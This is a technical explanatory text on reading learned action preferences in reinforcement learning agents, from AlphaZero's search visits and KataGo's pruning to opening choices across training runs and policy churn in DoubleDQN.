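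The visits themselves depend on the prior, the values and the length of the search. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out how. They define the visit distribution with one extra visit per action, to avoid dividing by zero:

visits(a) = (1 + N(a)) / (K + N)

K is the number of actions, and N(a) and N are the action's visit count and the total, as in the PUCT rule. They then define the weight of the prior:

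λ = c × √N / (K + N)

Substituting these into the PUCT rule turns the score of an action into Q(a) + λ × P(a) / visits(a). Each visit shrinks the bonus of the highest-scoring action, so the scores tend to level out. Grill and colleagues show that the distribution y at which all the scores are equal is also the one that maximises:

[sum of y(a) × Q(a) over all actions a] − λ × KL(P, y)

The first term favours actions with high values and the second penalises departures from the prior. A search therefore solves, approximately, the same kind of problem as training with a reference policy. The prior is the reference and λ takes the place of the temperature. The solution is:

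y(a) = λ × P(a) / (m − Q(a))

where m is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

With 20 actions and c at 1.25, λ falls from 0.126 after 50 simulations to 0.043 after 800. Suppose the prior gives two of the 20 moves nearly 0.5 each. The better move needs a value lead of about 0.15 after 50 simulations, but only 0.05 after 800, for the ideal visit shares to be 0.73 and 0.27. If both value estimates stay fixed with a lead of 0.05, the better move's ideal share still rises from 0.60 after 50 simulations to 0.73 after 800.

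The divergence in this objective runs in the opposite direction from the one in Schulman and colleagues' formula, so bad moves keep more probability. Under a softmax, a move's probability shrinks exponentially as its value falls, whereas y shrinks only in proportion to 1/(m − Q(a)). If one of the two moves is worse by 0.5, a quarter of the range from loss to win, its ideal share after 800 simulations is still 4%, compared with about 0.001% under a softmax with the same λ. Converting AlphaZero's probabilities into values with the softmax rule would therefore badly underestimate how poor the move is.

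If y stays fixed, no action's share of the visits can differ from y by more than (K − 1)/(K + N), where K is the number of actions and N the number of simulations. For 20 actions, this limit is 0.27 after 50 simulations and 0.023 after 800. In a real search the values and λ keep changing, so y changes too and the bound is only a guide. Grill and colleagues tested indirectly how closely visits follow y by replacing the visit distribution with y in a scaled-down MuZero. On Ms. Pacman with 5 simulations per move, the modified program scored far higher, mostly because y was a better training target for the prior. With 50 simulations, using y as the target made no noticeable difference. The theory predicts this if the two distributions are nearly identical by then, although game scores do not measure the distance between them.

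This reading of the visits requires enough simulations, but not a converged network. The same is not true of taking the move with the highest prior to be the best move, because the prior changes as training repeats the cycle. In an idealised case, the prior is trained to match each visit distribution exactly, every search uses 800 simulations, and the better of the two moves always leads by 0.05. That move's prior rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.87 and 0.94 over three rounds. A prior of 0.73 therefore reflects how many rounds have passed as well as how much better the move is.

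Plots of the moves AlphaZero plays also depend on T, the temperature applied to the visit counts. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, varied T in Connect Four and found that the probability of optimal moves began to fall only when T rose above 0.5. Below that, T affected which positions the agents reached. At the lowest temperatures, the agents replayed a few popular games, whose positions made up 75–90% of the states they visited. This is another reason to compare policies on fixed probe states.

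### Probability left behind by exploration

Some of the visits that the prior learns to predict were never meant to find the best move. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how his program KataGo, like AlphaZero, mixes noise into the prior at the root:

P = 0.75 × P_raw + 0.25 × noise

The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random probabilities that sum to one. With the settings for Go, most of the noise in any draw goes to a few moves. A move with a raw prior of 0.001 that received 0.6 of the noise would enter the search with a prior of 0.15.

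Wu noticed that the search could still miss a good move found this way, because a bad first evaluation might stop it from looking further. KataGo therefore gives every root move that has received at least one simulation a minimum number of them:

minimum(a) = √(2 × P(a) × N)

After 600 simulations, the move with the noisy prior of 0.15 must have at least 14 visits. Most such moves are bad, and if training used the raw visit counts, the prior would learn to predict visits caused only by the exploration rule.

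Wu's remedy is *policy target pruning*. After the search, KataGo finds the most visited move and holds its PUCT score fixed. It then removes up to the forced minimum number of simulations from each other move, as long as that move's score stays below the fixed score. A move left with a single simulation is dropped from the training target. Suppose the most visited move has a value of 0.5, a prior of 0.6 and 500 of the 600 simulations, and the noisy move has a value of 0. With KataGo's c of 1.1, the most visited move scores 0.53, and pruning cuts the noisy move from 14 simulations to 7. The ordinary rule would have chosen those 7 anyway, given the noisy prior. Pruning therefore removes the effect of the forced simulations but leaves some of the effect of the noise.

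Wu plots the policies of two networks on one Go position, using colour to show the logarithm of each move's probability. The network trained with forced simulations and pruning gives less probability to many bad moves near the edges of the board. The logarithmic scale, which starts at about 0.0002, makes the difference visible. This position is only an illustration, but Wu also ran training without the two techniques. After about two days' worth of computation, the program without them had a rating of 1,276 Elo, against 1,329 for the full version, and would have needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) reports that adding both techniques to Go-Exploit, another AlphaZero-style program, also made it learn more from the same amount of data. Both experiments measure playing strength and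 test forced simulations and pruning together, so neither shows how much pruning alone reduces the probability that the policy gives to bad moves.

In an AlphaZero-style plot, a small probability on a bad move is weak evidence that the network has learned to value the move, since it may be left over from noise added to the training searches. The size of this leftover probability depends partly on the program. KataGo adds noise only on the quarter of turns when it runs a full search, and it trains the prior only on those searches. On the other turns it runs a much shorter search without noise. Pooling the visit shares from all the turns of a game would therefore mix two kinds of search.

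### Equally good actions

If north and east are worth the same, a policy that goes north 73% of the time earns as much reward as one that splits evenly or never goes north. The split must therefore come from the training algorithm or from chance.

With an entropy bonus, actions with equal soft values end up with equal probabilities, and with a reference policy they keep their reference proportions. A Q-learning agent picks one of the tied actions, perhaps because of a tiny estimation error, and may switch after the next update. In a plain policy gradient without a baseline, every rewarded trip north or east raises the logit of the direction taken. These changes cancel out on average, but nothing corrects an imbalance within a single run, so the policy can drift far toward one direction.

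When all actions have equal values, AlphaZero preserves the existing split between their probabilities, because the formula for y gives back the prior. Wu likewise observes that visits under PUCT are roughly proportional to the prior when values are constant, and his informal tests suggest that this property helps the prior converge. He found that other search formulas could disrupt training even when they made the program stronger in matches. Preserving the prior also means that if early training produces a preference of 0.73 against 0.27 between two equally good openings, that preference can survive indefinitely, and a run with another seed may settle on the reverse.

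Ties can therefore look like strong, stable preferences. To recognise a tie, a researcher needs action values from a source other than the policy, such as an exact solver for a small game or many simulated games from each move.

### Many rewards for one policy

Even a researcher who has a converged policy and knows every action value can't be certain what reward the agent was trained on. Ng and Russell made this point in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), a paper on inferring rewards from behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Many less trivial rewards usually fit the agent's behaviour too.

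For example, a designer could add a blue tile to the maze that gives the agent 5 points when it steps on and takes 5 away when it steps off. If there is no discounting and the agent always reaches the exit, the points cancel on every route. Every action taken from the tile is worth 5 less than it would be without the bonus, but subtracting the same number from all the action values in a state changes neither their order nor their softmax. Agents trained with and without the bonus can therefore have identical probabilities in every state, and a plot of those probabilities would not show that stepping on the tile earns points.

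Later work by Skalse and colleagues, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describes how much of the reward each kind of data leaves undetermined. If a policy is a softmax over its values, its action probabilities narrow down the reward more than a list of optimal actions does, because they show the sizes of the gaps between values as well as their order. But they cannot rule out changes like the blue tile, and a reader needs to know the temperature to calculate the gaps.

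## Case studies: reading preferences during a search

DeepMind published the best-known displays of a program's action preferences, one for Go in 2016 and one for chess in 2018. Each shows how a search selected a move in a single position.

### One move in Go and one in chess

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero, which beat the professional Go player Fan Hui in 2015. To explain one of AlphaGo's moves in an informal game against him, the paper prints the same board several times with a different quantity on each copy. One board shows the policy network's probability for each move, and another shows the share of simulations that began with it. Three others show values: the value network's estimate of the position after each move, the average of its estimates throughout the search tree, and the average result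 of quick games played to the end. AlphaGo chose the move that began the most simulations.

Separate boards are useful because a move's share of the visits depends on both the prior and the values. A move that has a low prior probability but ends up with most of the visits must have had high values in the search, and the reader can check whether the value network and the quick games gave it similar values. The policy network was trained on the games of strong human players, so its probabilities predict what such a player would do, and a large gap between a move's probability and its share of the visits shows that the search result differed from that prediction. AlphaZero's prior is trained to predict the results of the program's own searches, so the same gap there would mean that the network had predicted the search result poorly.

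Agreement between the boards is weaker evidence, because visits roughly follow the prior whenever the moves have similar values.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018) shows how AlphaZero's search develops from one position in a game against the chess engine Stockfish. It draws the search tree after 100 simulations, then after 1,000, and so on up to a million. Each drawing shows the ten most visited positions as circles, with the estimated value inside and a thicker border for more visits. AlphaZero considered advancing a pawn to c6 but eventually advanced a different one to d5.

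The prior at the root stays fixed during a search, so a change in the preferred move must come from new value estimates or from the shrinking weight of the prior. The drawings leave out the priors, so a reader cannot tell whether AlphaZero explored c6 because the network gave it a high prior or because its first value estimates were good.

Visit shares also lag behind the search. Suppose that after 1,000 simulations at the maze junction, north has 700 visits and east has 300, and that after 2,000 they have 800 and 1,200. North's share is still 40%, but only 100 of the last 1,000 simulations went there. Mean values lag in the same way. If north's mean fell from 0.60 to 0.58 between the two snapshots, the 100 new simulations must have averaged (800 × 0.58 − 700 × 0.60) / 100 = 0.44. The plot would show a drop of only 0.02, even though the search had found north to be much worse than it first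 looked. Subtracting the visit counts and total values in one snapshot from those in the next reveals these changes.

A million simulations is also far more than the 800 per move that AlphaZero used in training. Silver and colleagues report that the program examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, so a search of that size takes around 12 seconds. A prior that disagrees with the million-simulation search may still accurately predict the result of an 800-simulation search, which is what it was trained to do. The longer search usually chooses the better move, since AlphaZero's playing strength rose with thinking time in their tests, but this average trend does not prove that d5 was better than c6.

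DeepMind chose both positions for publication, and a search that overturns an early favourite is more interesting to print than one that confirms the obvious move. The examples therefore show that such reversals happen, but not how often. A researcher could estimate the frequency by drawing positions at random and counting how many times the most visited move differs from the move with the highest prior.

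The displays also lack a counterfactual, since nobody reran the Go search with a different prior, or the chess search with altered values along one line, to see whether the choice would change. The Go figure marks the reply AlphaGo predicted and reports that Fan Hui, who had played a different move, later said he preferred the predicted one. His remark supports the program's evaluation of that reply, but it isn't evidence of how the prior and the values combined to produce AlphaGo's own move.

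### Taking the search away

The simplest counterfactual is to switch off the search and let the network play its most probable move, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela's network in the tournament between layers described earlier. Grupen and colleagues keep the search on but argue that it hides faults in the network. Their noughts-and-crosses program played optimally despite many wrong value estimates. It ran 25 simulations per move, and with three squares left there are at most 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 continuations. The search can therefore reach the endings and score them by the rules, so a wrong value estimate does little harm.

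Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes the training in two ways. In *value-informed selection* (VIS), the program chooses some moves from the visit distribution as usual and others from a softmax over the network's values for the positions one move ahead. If the network overrates a move, the program will now sometimes play it, and the result of the game corrects the estimate. The second change, *value-informed symmetric augmentation* (VISA), is based on the game's symmetries. Rotating or mirroring the board does not affect who is winning, while swapping the players' pieces reverses the result. For each position in the training data, the program generates such copies and adds the one whose estimated value differs most from the original's.

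On ordinary noughts and crosses, the average squared value error on positions neglected in training fell from 1.44 to 0.64. Larger games have too many positions to check every one, so to find neglected ones the researchers had a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move that its search rated least likely. They kept the endgame positions with a squared value error above 1, which gave 10,241 for 4 × 4 noughts and crosses and 52,768 for Connect Four.

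| Average over these positions | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 noughts and crosses: squared value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4 × 4 noughts and crosses: policy-value divergence | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four: squared value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four: policy-value divergence | 0.975 | 0.425 |

The value errors fell by about half but are still large. Wins count as 1 and losses as −1, so a network that predicted a draw for every position would have a squared error of at most 1, which is lower than VISA-VIS's error here. The comparison also favours VISA-VIS because the positions were chosen because AlphaZero misjudged them, so a new AlphaZero run with another seed might also have done better. This is less of a concern on the 4 × 4 board, where three separately trained AlphaZero models all made large errors on the positions.

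The fall in divergence is harder to interpret because of the flat softmax discussed in the first section. In a Connect Four position with one winning column and six losing ones, the divergence would be 0.59 (using natural logarithms) even if the values were perfect and the search always chose the win. This is higher than VISA-VIS's average of 0.425.

The flat softmax may also explain an odd result from the smaller game. Grupen and colleagues found that a version of AlphaZero trained on games that began from random positions had the most accurate values of all, yet a higher policy-value divergence than standard AlphaZero. They conclude that a network's values can be accurate and still be inconsistent with its policy. But better values also lead a search to concentrate its visits on fewer moves, which raises the divergence from a flat softmax even when both distributions favour the same move.

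The policy in this measure is the visit distribution, and the study includes no games without search, so it does not show how well the prior would play by itself.

Neumann and Gros address that question with a thought experiment. They write that replacing a trained AlphaZero's policy output with a uniform distribution would make its play only somewhat worse, whereas replacing its value output with a random function would make it play almost at random. They offer this as an intuitive explanation and report no measurements.

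The first half is plausible for small games. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, the prior is uniform, c is 1.25, and one move is worth 0.2 more than each of the others. The formula for the ideal visit shares then gives that move 44% of the visits after 50 simulations and 80% after 800. The first half is less plausible for Go, where an opening position has up to 361 legal moves and trying each of them once would use nearly half of an 800-simulation search.

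The second half depends on what replaces the values. Random values mislead the search towards positions that happened to draw high numbers, whereas a uniform prior is only uninformative. A fairer comparison would give every position the same value. The visits would then roughly follow the prior, as Wu observed for PUCT, and the program would play much as its policy network does alone. The thought experiment is good evidence that the search relies on its values, but it does not show that the prior contains little knowledge of the game.

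### Learning when to start again

Muñoz-Gil, Briegel and Caraglio (2025), in *Learning to reset in target search problems*, studied a task whose best strategy is known. This makes an agent's preferences easier to check than in chess, where nobody knows the best move in most positions. A walker starts at the origin of a line and takes random steps until it reaches a target at a fixed distance. At each step it can continue or reset to the origin. Resetting helps because a walker that has drifted the wrong way may take an extremely long time to come back. The best strategy, called *sharp resetting*, is to reset after a fixed number of steps that depends on the distance to the target.

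The agent's state is the number of steps since its last reset, so a single curve of the probability of resetting at each step count shows the whole policy. The agent stores a positive weight for each action, and the code in the accompanying tutorial, rl_opts' *Learning to reset in target search problems*, divides each weight by their sum to get the probabilities. Doubling both weights therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, unlike doubling logits. The weights start out equal, so the curve is a flat line at 0.5 before training.

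At every distance tested, the trained agents found on average more than 96% as many targets as sharp resetting did. The curve dips well below 0.5 at low counter values, rises steeply near the best reset time and then levels off at 0.5 again. The rise comes later for more distant targets.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues explain that the probabilities in the last stretch have stayed at their starting value because the agent usually resets earlier and so rarely gets there. These probabilities therefore don't show that the agent is undecided about whether to reset after a long walk.

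A simplified curve shows how rarely. Suppose that the probability of resetting is 0.01 at counters 0 to 29 and 0.5 from 30 onwards. The chance that a walk ends in a reset at counter t is:

P(reset at t) = π(reset|t) × [product of (1 − π(reset|u)) over all earlier counters u]

If we ignore walks that find the target, 74% of walks reach counter 30, and half of those reset there. Fewer than one in a thousand reach counter 40. A reset probability of 0.5 at every step produces decisive behaviour, since only an eighth of the walks are still going after three steps. A probability of 0.01 would look like zero on most plots, but it ends 26% of the walks before counter 30.

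The example also shows why an action's frequency can't replace its probability in each state. This agent resets in about 3.6% of its decisions, although no state has a reset probability of 3.6%. The frequency depends on how often the agent is in each state, so changing the probabilities at low counters would alter the frequency by changing how many walks reach high counters.

The learned curve may rise steeply because the agents learned to reset at that point, or because they learned only to avoid resetting earlier and their reset probability from then on stayed at its initial value of 0.5. The agents behave the same way in either case. Training another set of agents from an initial reset probability of 0.2 could help to distinguish the two explanations. If the curve then levelled off at 0.2, the height of its last stretch would come from the initial probability rather than from learning.

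Muñoz-Gil and colleagues convert the curves into distributions of reset times with a calculation like the one above, and the peak lies close to the best reset time. The curves are averages over the 20 most efficient of 190 agents, so they describe successful rather than typical learning.

The curves also show that the probability of resetting is too high at the lowest counters, where a walker has barely left the origin and gains nothing by going back. The learning rule causes this error by passing each reward back to earlier actions with an exponential discount. With the setting that the tutorial lists for the nearest target, an action taken 30 steps before the reward gets only about 2% of the credit. More training steadily reduced the error. The agents also found more targets when the researchers set the probability of resetting to zero for counters below 5, which confirms that the early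 resets were a fault in the policy.

A harder version takes place on a plane and adds a third action, turning in a random direction. The state has two counters, one for steps since the last turn and one for steps since the last reset. Every reset also sets the turn counter to zero, so the turn counter can never exceed the reset counter. A heat map of the probabilities over both counters therefore includes a triangle of impossible states, where the three actions stay at their initial probabilities of one third each. A reader who did not know this might think the agent had failed to learn a preference in a large part of its world.

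No optimal strategy is known for this version. The researchers' baseline was a simple rule: walk straight for slightly more than the distance to the target, turn once and reset after about 1.2 times that distance. The best agents turned at roughly the target's distance, made a few short legs nearby and reset only after about twice that distance. At some distances they found clearly more targets than the baseline. The heat maps show what these agents tend to do, but the comparison tests whole policies, so it can't determine whether the gain comes from the late reset, the short legs or both.

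### From a plot to a formula

*Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) goes further and turns a reading into a rule that can be tested piece by piece. Its agent adjusts the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs. The algorithm starts with a random string of n bits and searches for the string of all ones, using only the number of ones in each string. In each round it makes λₘ mutated copies of its current string and picks the best. It then makes λ꜀ new strings by mixing that copy with the current string, and keeps the best result if it is at least as good as the current string. α scales the mutation rate, and β scales the share of bits taken from the mutated copy.

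The state is the current number of ones, and the agent picks each setting from a menu of seven values. It learned by Q-learning, so the plots show the settings with the highest estimated value rather than probabilities. The researchers trained networks on six string lengths up to 2,000 and drew all their choices on the same axes, next to an earlier rule from theory that sets both λₘ and λ꜀ to √(n / (n − ones)). They then wrote down what they saw:

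- λₘ is 1 until 95% of the bits are correct, and follows the theoretical rule after that.
- α is 0.001 until 95% of the bits are correct, and 1 after that.
- λ꜀ is always twice the theoretical value.
- β showed no clear pattern, so it stays at 1.

The second line goes beyond the plot, since the lowest α the agent could choose was 0.25. For the first 95% of the task under this rule, the algorithm makes one copy and nearly always flips a single bit in it. Mixing two strings that differ in one bit can only reproduce one of them, and the algorithm does not evaluate such duplicates. The rule therefore amounts to flipping one random bit and keeping the result if it is no worse, and λ꜀ has almost no effect. A reader can learn little about what makes the algorithm fast from a pattern in the plotted λ꜀ at that stage.

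The researchers tested the rule on strings of up to 40,000 bits, 20 times longer than any the networks had trained on. They also replaced parts of it with the theoretical settings. These are the average numbers of evaluations per bit at length 40,000:

| Settings that follow the new rule | Evaluations per bit |
|---|---|
| None (theory only) | 6.88 |
| λₘ | 6.60 |
| α | 6.16 |
| λ꜀ | 6.08 |
| λₘ and λ꜀ | 6.17 |
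| α and λ꜀ | 5.36 |
| λₘ, α and λ꜀ | 5.01 |

The full rule saves about 75,000 evaluations on a string of this length. The partial versions provide the counterfactuals that the AlphaGo and AlphaZero figures lack. Adding the rule for λₘ to the rule for λ꜀ makes the algorithm slightly slower, but adding it when α also follows the new rule makes the algorithm faster. A separate plot for each setting would not show this interaction. Making a single copy helps mainly when the mutation flips few bits, because there are no other copies to choose from if several flip at once.

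Nguyen and colleagues also tested another reading of the plots. On some string lengths, α seemed to start high, drop and rise again, so they wrote a rule with this U-shape. It averaged about 6.21 evaluations per bit over seven lengths. The simpler rule for α, with the other settings left at their theoretical values, averaged 6.04. They call the difference small, which matches these figures if they tested the U-shape in the same way. When several curves look plausible on a noisy plot, this kind of comparison gives a reason to choose one.

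They then let an automatic tuning program adjust the numbers in the rule. The switching points hardly moved, from 0.95 to about 0.96, but the multiplier for λ꜀ rose from 2 to 4.89, and the number of evaluations per bit fell from about 5.0 to 4.7. The researchers had therefore read the timing of the switch well but set λ꜀ far too low. The agent's menu may partly explain this, because it stopped at 64. For a string of 2,000 bits, 4.89 times the theoretical value exceeds 64 when fewer than a dozen bits are still wrong, so the networks could not have chosen it there. The tuning program searched only multipliers from 1 to 5, so the best value may be higher still.

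A formula that works on new problem sizes is much stronger evidence than a description of a curve, because its numerical predictions could have failed. However, this evidence mainly supports the claim that the algorithm works well with these settings. It does not establish that the networks computed anything like the formula. The settings the networks chose were less regular than the formula's and, for λ꜀, far from the best. The researchers also kept only the best of five training runs for each setup, so other runs may have learned different preferences.

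A second training method, the policy-gradient algorithm PPO, yielded no rule to write down. Its best policies kept λₘ and λ꜀ at 1 and α at 0.25 throughout, while β jumped randomly among values above 1. With λ꜀ at 1, any β of 1 or more makes the algorithm take every bit from the mutated copy, so what looks like confusion was a choice among equivalent actions.

Learned preferences can also be useful as hints, without being written down as a rule. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies*, had a language model write and revise short programs for problems such as scheduling jobs on machines. They ran each program, sampled the states it visited and checked which action a trained policy ranked highest in each. They gave the disagreements to the language model as suggestions for revision, but selected the final program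 by its results alone. On problems with ten jobs and ten machines, the programs' schedules took 913 time units on average, compared with 977 for the trained policy. Programs that copied the policy's preferences exactly would have inherited its weaknesses. The hints seem to have helped only a little, since the better of two methods without them averaged 921.

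## How preferences change during training

Researchers usually plot a policy across training to find out when the agent learned something. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) did this for chess. They trained AlphaZero from random weights for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each step updated the network on 4,096 positions drawn from the latest million self-play positions. In the self-play games, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. Their opening curves show only the prior, which is the network's move probabilities before any search, whereas the earlier chart by Silver and colleagues counted moves played after a search.

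### AlphaZero's opening moves

AlphaZero's prior initially gave each of White's 20 legal first moves a probability of about 5%, and it stayed close to uniform for some 25,000 steps. It then changed quickly. The network adopted 1. e4 and 1. d4, which each advance a central pawn two squares, within about 30,000 steps, and most of the rise of 1. e4 took only 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Black's four most familiar replies to 1. e4 started with a combined probability of 20%, as expected for four of 20 legal moves, and reached 80% by step 60,000. Some preferences didn't last. After 1. e4 e5, the network adopted both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 as White's next move, then dropped 2. d4 almost as fast. A plot with one checkpoint every 100,000 steps would have missed this.

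A uniform distribution over 20 moves has an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the first-move entropy was 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three runs with different seeds, about the same as for seven or eight equally likely moves. The networks may have rated fewer moves than that as good, because the prior also learns to predict visits caused by exploration noise. For example, a policy that splits evenly between five moves has an entropy of 2.32 bits, but if it spreads a tenth of its probability evenly over the other 15 moves, the entropy rises to 2.95 bits.

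McGrath and colleagues compared the timing of these changes with what the value output had learned. At each checkpoint, they used positions from human games to fit a formula that predicts the network's value estimates from standard chess concepts. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, began to matter at around 16,000 steps. From 32,000 steps, king safety, threats and mobility mattered too. The researchers suggest that once the network can roughly estimate what the pieces are worth, sensible openings start to bring a tangible advantage. The order of events fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since anything that improved the value estimates in general could have produced the same order. Starting a run with a network that can already estimate piece values would test the explanation. If it is right, the opening preferences should narrow earlier.

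The onset of opening preferences at 25,000 steps depends on the training settings. Training began with a store of a million positions from random games. At 4,096 positions per step, these lasted fewer than 250 steps, so running out of them did not end the flat stretch. The program replaced the network that plays the games after every 1,000 steps, and had done so 25 times before the openings took shape. Replacing the network more or less often would move the onset.

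The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, also affects the later part of the curves. McGrath and colleagues describe how the openings were slowly refined over hundreds of thousands of steps. They cut the learning rate to a tenth after 100,000 steps, and again after 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000. The onset came before the first cut, so the cuts can't have caused it. But smaller adjustments slow down any change, so the curves may change little in the second half of the plot as much because of the cuts as because the network had little left to learn.

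### Four runs and two favourite replies

The Ruy Lopez is one of the oldest openings in chess. Both sides advance the king's pawn and bring out a knight, and White then moves a bishop to b5. After a million steps, four training runs that differed in their seed gave Black's main replies these prior probabilities:

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (the Berlin defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
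| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

The total variation distance between the first two runs, with all the unlisted moves pooled, is (0.873 + 0.872 + 0.001 + 0.002) / 2 = 0.87. Turning one policy into the other would mean moving 87% of the probability. The distance between the first and fourth runs, calculated the same way, is 0.03.

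A researcher who had only the second run could conclude that AlphaZero came to prefer the Berlin defence soon after mastering the basics, while human opinion changed slowly. Grandmasters long thought the Berlin slightly worse for Black than 3...a6, until Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, championed it at the top level. McGrath and colleagues draw this contrast from one such run. A researcher who had only the first run would instead report that AlphaZero had confirmed the traditional choice. Each conclusion is accurate for one network but wrong as a general claim about what AlphaZero learns from chess. Averaging the runs is no better, because it gives the two replies 49% and 45%, a split that none of the four networks had.

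In every run, the two replies together have between 93% and 95% of the probability, and 3...Bc5 has almost none.

McGrath and colleagues say the split is unsurprising because the two replies don't differ much in opening theory. As described earlier, AlphaZero's training tends to preserve whatever imbalance arises between equally good moves. The table alone can't confirm that this happened here, but each network's value estimates for the positions after 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 would help. If each network's estimates for the two positions were about equal, the preference would look like a tie settled by chance. If they were clearly higher for the move that network preferred, the training runs would have produced different evaluations of the position.

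The timing was more consistent across runs than the choice of reply. The range of openings narrowed rapidly in several runs, and a second run closely reproduced the order in which chess concepts became detectable in the network. Agreement between two runs is stronger evidence for a pattern that covers many concepts, layers and checkpoints than for a choice between two moves, which could easily match by chance.

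### Comparisons with human players

AlphaZero began training with many first moves and narrowed them, whereas human players' first moves became more varied over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly all of which began with 1. e4, the entropy of the first move was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play.

Part of this contrast comes from where the two records start. Entropy is highest, at 4.32 bits, when all 20 legal moves are equally likely, so any preference AlphaZero formed had to lower it. The earliest human game in the database dates from 1475, when players already had opinions about openings. AlphaZero's entropy also describes one network, while the human figure pools many players. If half of them always played 1. e4 and the other half always played 1. d4, the pooled entropy would be 1 bit even though no individual ever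 varied. McGrath and colleagues call their comparison narrow and note that the quality of recorded games differs between periods. Only 135 games cover the first four centuries, compared with roughly 10,000 for each decade of the twentieth.

Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, made a more independent check by reading a random sample of 100 games from each of three pairings: AlphaZero at 16,000 training steps against itself at 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000. In his view, the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material crudely and lost pieces in bad exchanges, while the version at 32,000 evaluated it soundly. He found that the main advance by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and that by 128,000 the program was much better at assessing which attacks would succeed.

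He gave these opinions before seeing the other results, and they match the order in which the concepts appeared in the value estimates. However, he may have known which checkpoint was playing which side. He was also judging games played with search, so his opinions support the account of what the program had learned by each stage but provide little evidence about the prior's preferences between particular openings.

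Kramnik remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before long-term positional play. McGrath and colleagues connect this to the entropy of the prior. If a search explores 20 moves equally in every position, looking two moves ahead takes 20 + 400 = 420 simulations, and a third move would take 8,000 more. If it explores only four moves in each position, 340 simulations are enough to look four moves ahead. A search with a flat prior therefore can't go deep enough to reveal the benefits of a slow plan. On this account, learning narrows the prior, which in turn determines what the program can learn next.

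The researchers tested his remark with 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones. The 64,000-step version scored 89% against the 32,000-step version in the tactical games and 88% in the positional ones, but this difference could easily be chance. The 128,000-step version scored 71% and 67% against the 64,000-step version. This larger gap is less likely to be chance, but each set used only ten openings, and McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

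### Policy churn

Changes in AlphaZero's openings look orderly on a plot of a million steps. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, looked at a much finer scale and found that the greedy action changes constantly in some agents. Their main agent was DoubleDQN, which learns Atari games by a version of Q-learning. It has an online network, which changes with every update, and a target network, an older copy that makes the training targets more stable. Shortly after the program refreshes the target network, that copy is exactly one update behind the online network. At those moments, the researchers took a batch of states from the agent's memory of past play and counted how many had a different greedy action in the two networks.

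In a typical run, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. The average over 15 games, with three seeds each, was about 9% for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. Each DoubleDQN update uses only 32 recorded moves. At 10% per update, the ten million updates of a full run change the greedy action about a million times in the average state. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of the original DQN agent, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

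Churn continued after learning had stopped. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update, even though the agent's play was arguably optimal. The researchers looked more closely at Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball, because it is small enough to solve exactly. Late in training, most of the changes were in states where the choice made no difference, such as when the ball was still high. The agent changed its greedy action less and less often in states where a mistake would greatly reduce its reward.

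However, when the researchers gave R2D2 three copies of every action, it did not switch especially often between copies of the same action, so the switches were not mainly between duplicates. These findings are compatible. In Pong, for example, moving up and moving down have different effects, but either may be harmless while the ball is far away.

Churn happens because all states share one set of weights. Suppose the action values at a junction are 0.600 for north and 0.595 for east, and an update based on a different junction raises east's value here by 0.01. East becomes the greedy action without any new experience at this junction. Under a softmax over the same values at a temperature of 0.1, the probability of north would only fall from 0.51 to 0.49. Churn may also explain the Racetrack teardrops that changed late in training while the action values hardly moved.

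Schaul and colleagues ran several experiments that support this explanation. Churn fell when they used a learning rule that widens the gaps between action values. It fell most when they froze all but the last layer of a partly trained network, which leaves a linear function of fixed features. Training on data from a fixed policy made little difference, so churn doesn't depend on the agent's changing behaviour. They conclude that churn requires both a deep network and noisy updates.

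The constant changes also make the agent try different actions. DoubleDQN normally picks a random action 1% of the time to explore. After an early phase with more random actions, the researchers could often reduce that rate to zero without harming the agent's scores. When they instead made the agent act with its target network, which changes only every 7,500 updates, performance sometimes fell. With both changes together, performance collapsed in most games. A new greedy action at one checkpoint may therefore be one that the agent will soon try and then abandon.

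The agent kept most of the exploration benefit when it acted with a copy of its network refreshed only every 1,000 updates, so it needed far less churn than it produced. Removing random moves harmed R2D2 more than it harmed this agent and seemed to worsen R2D2's exploration in about half the games, so churn can't be relied on to replace deliberate exploration.

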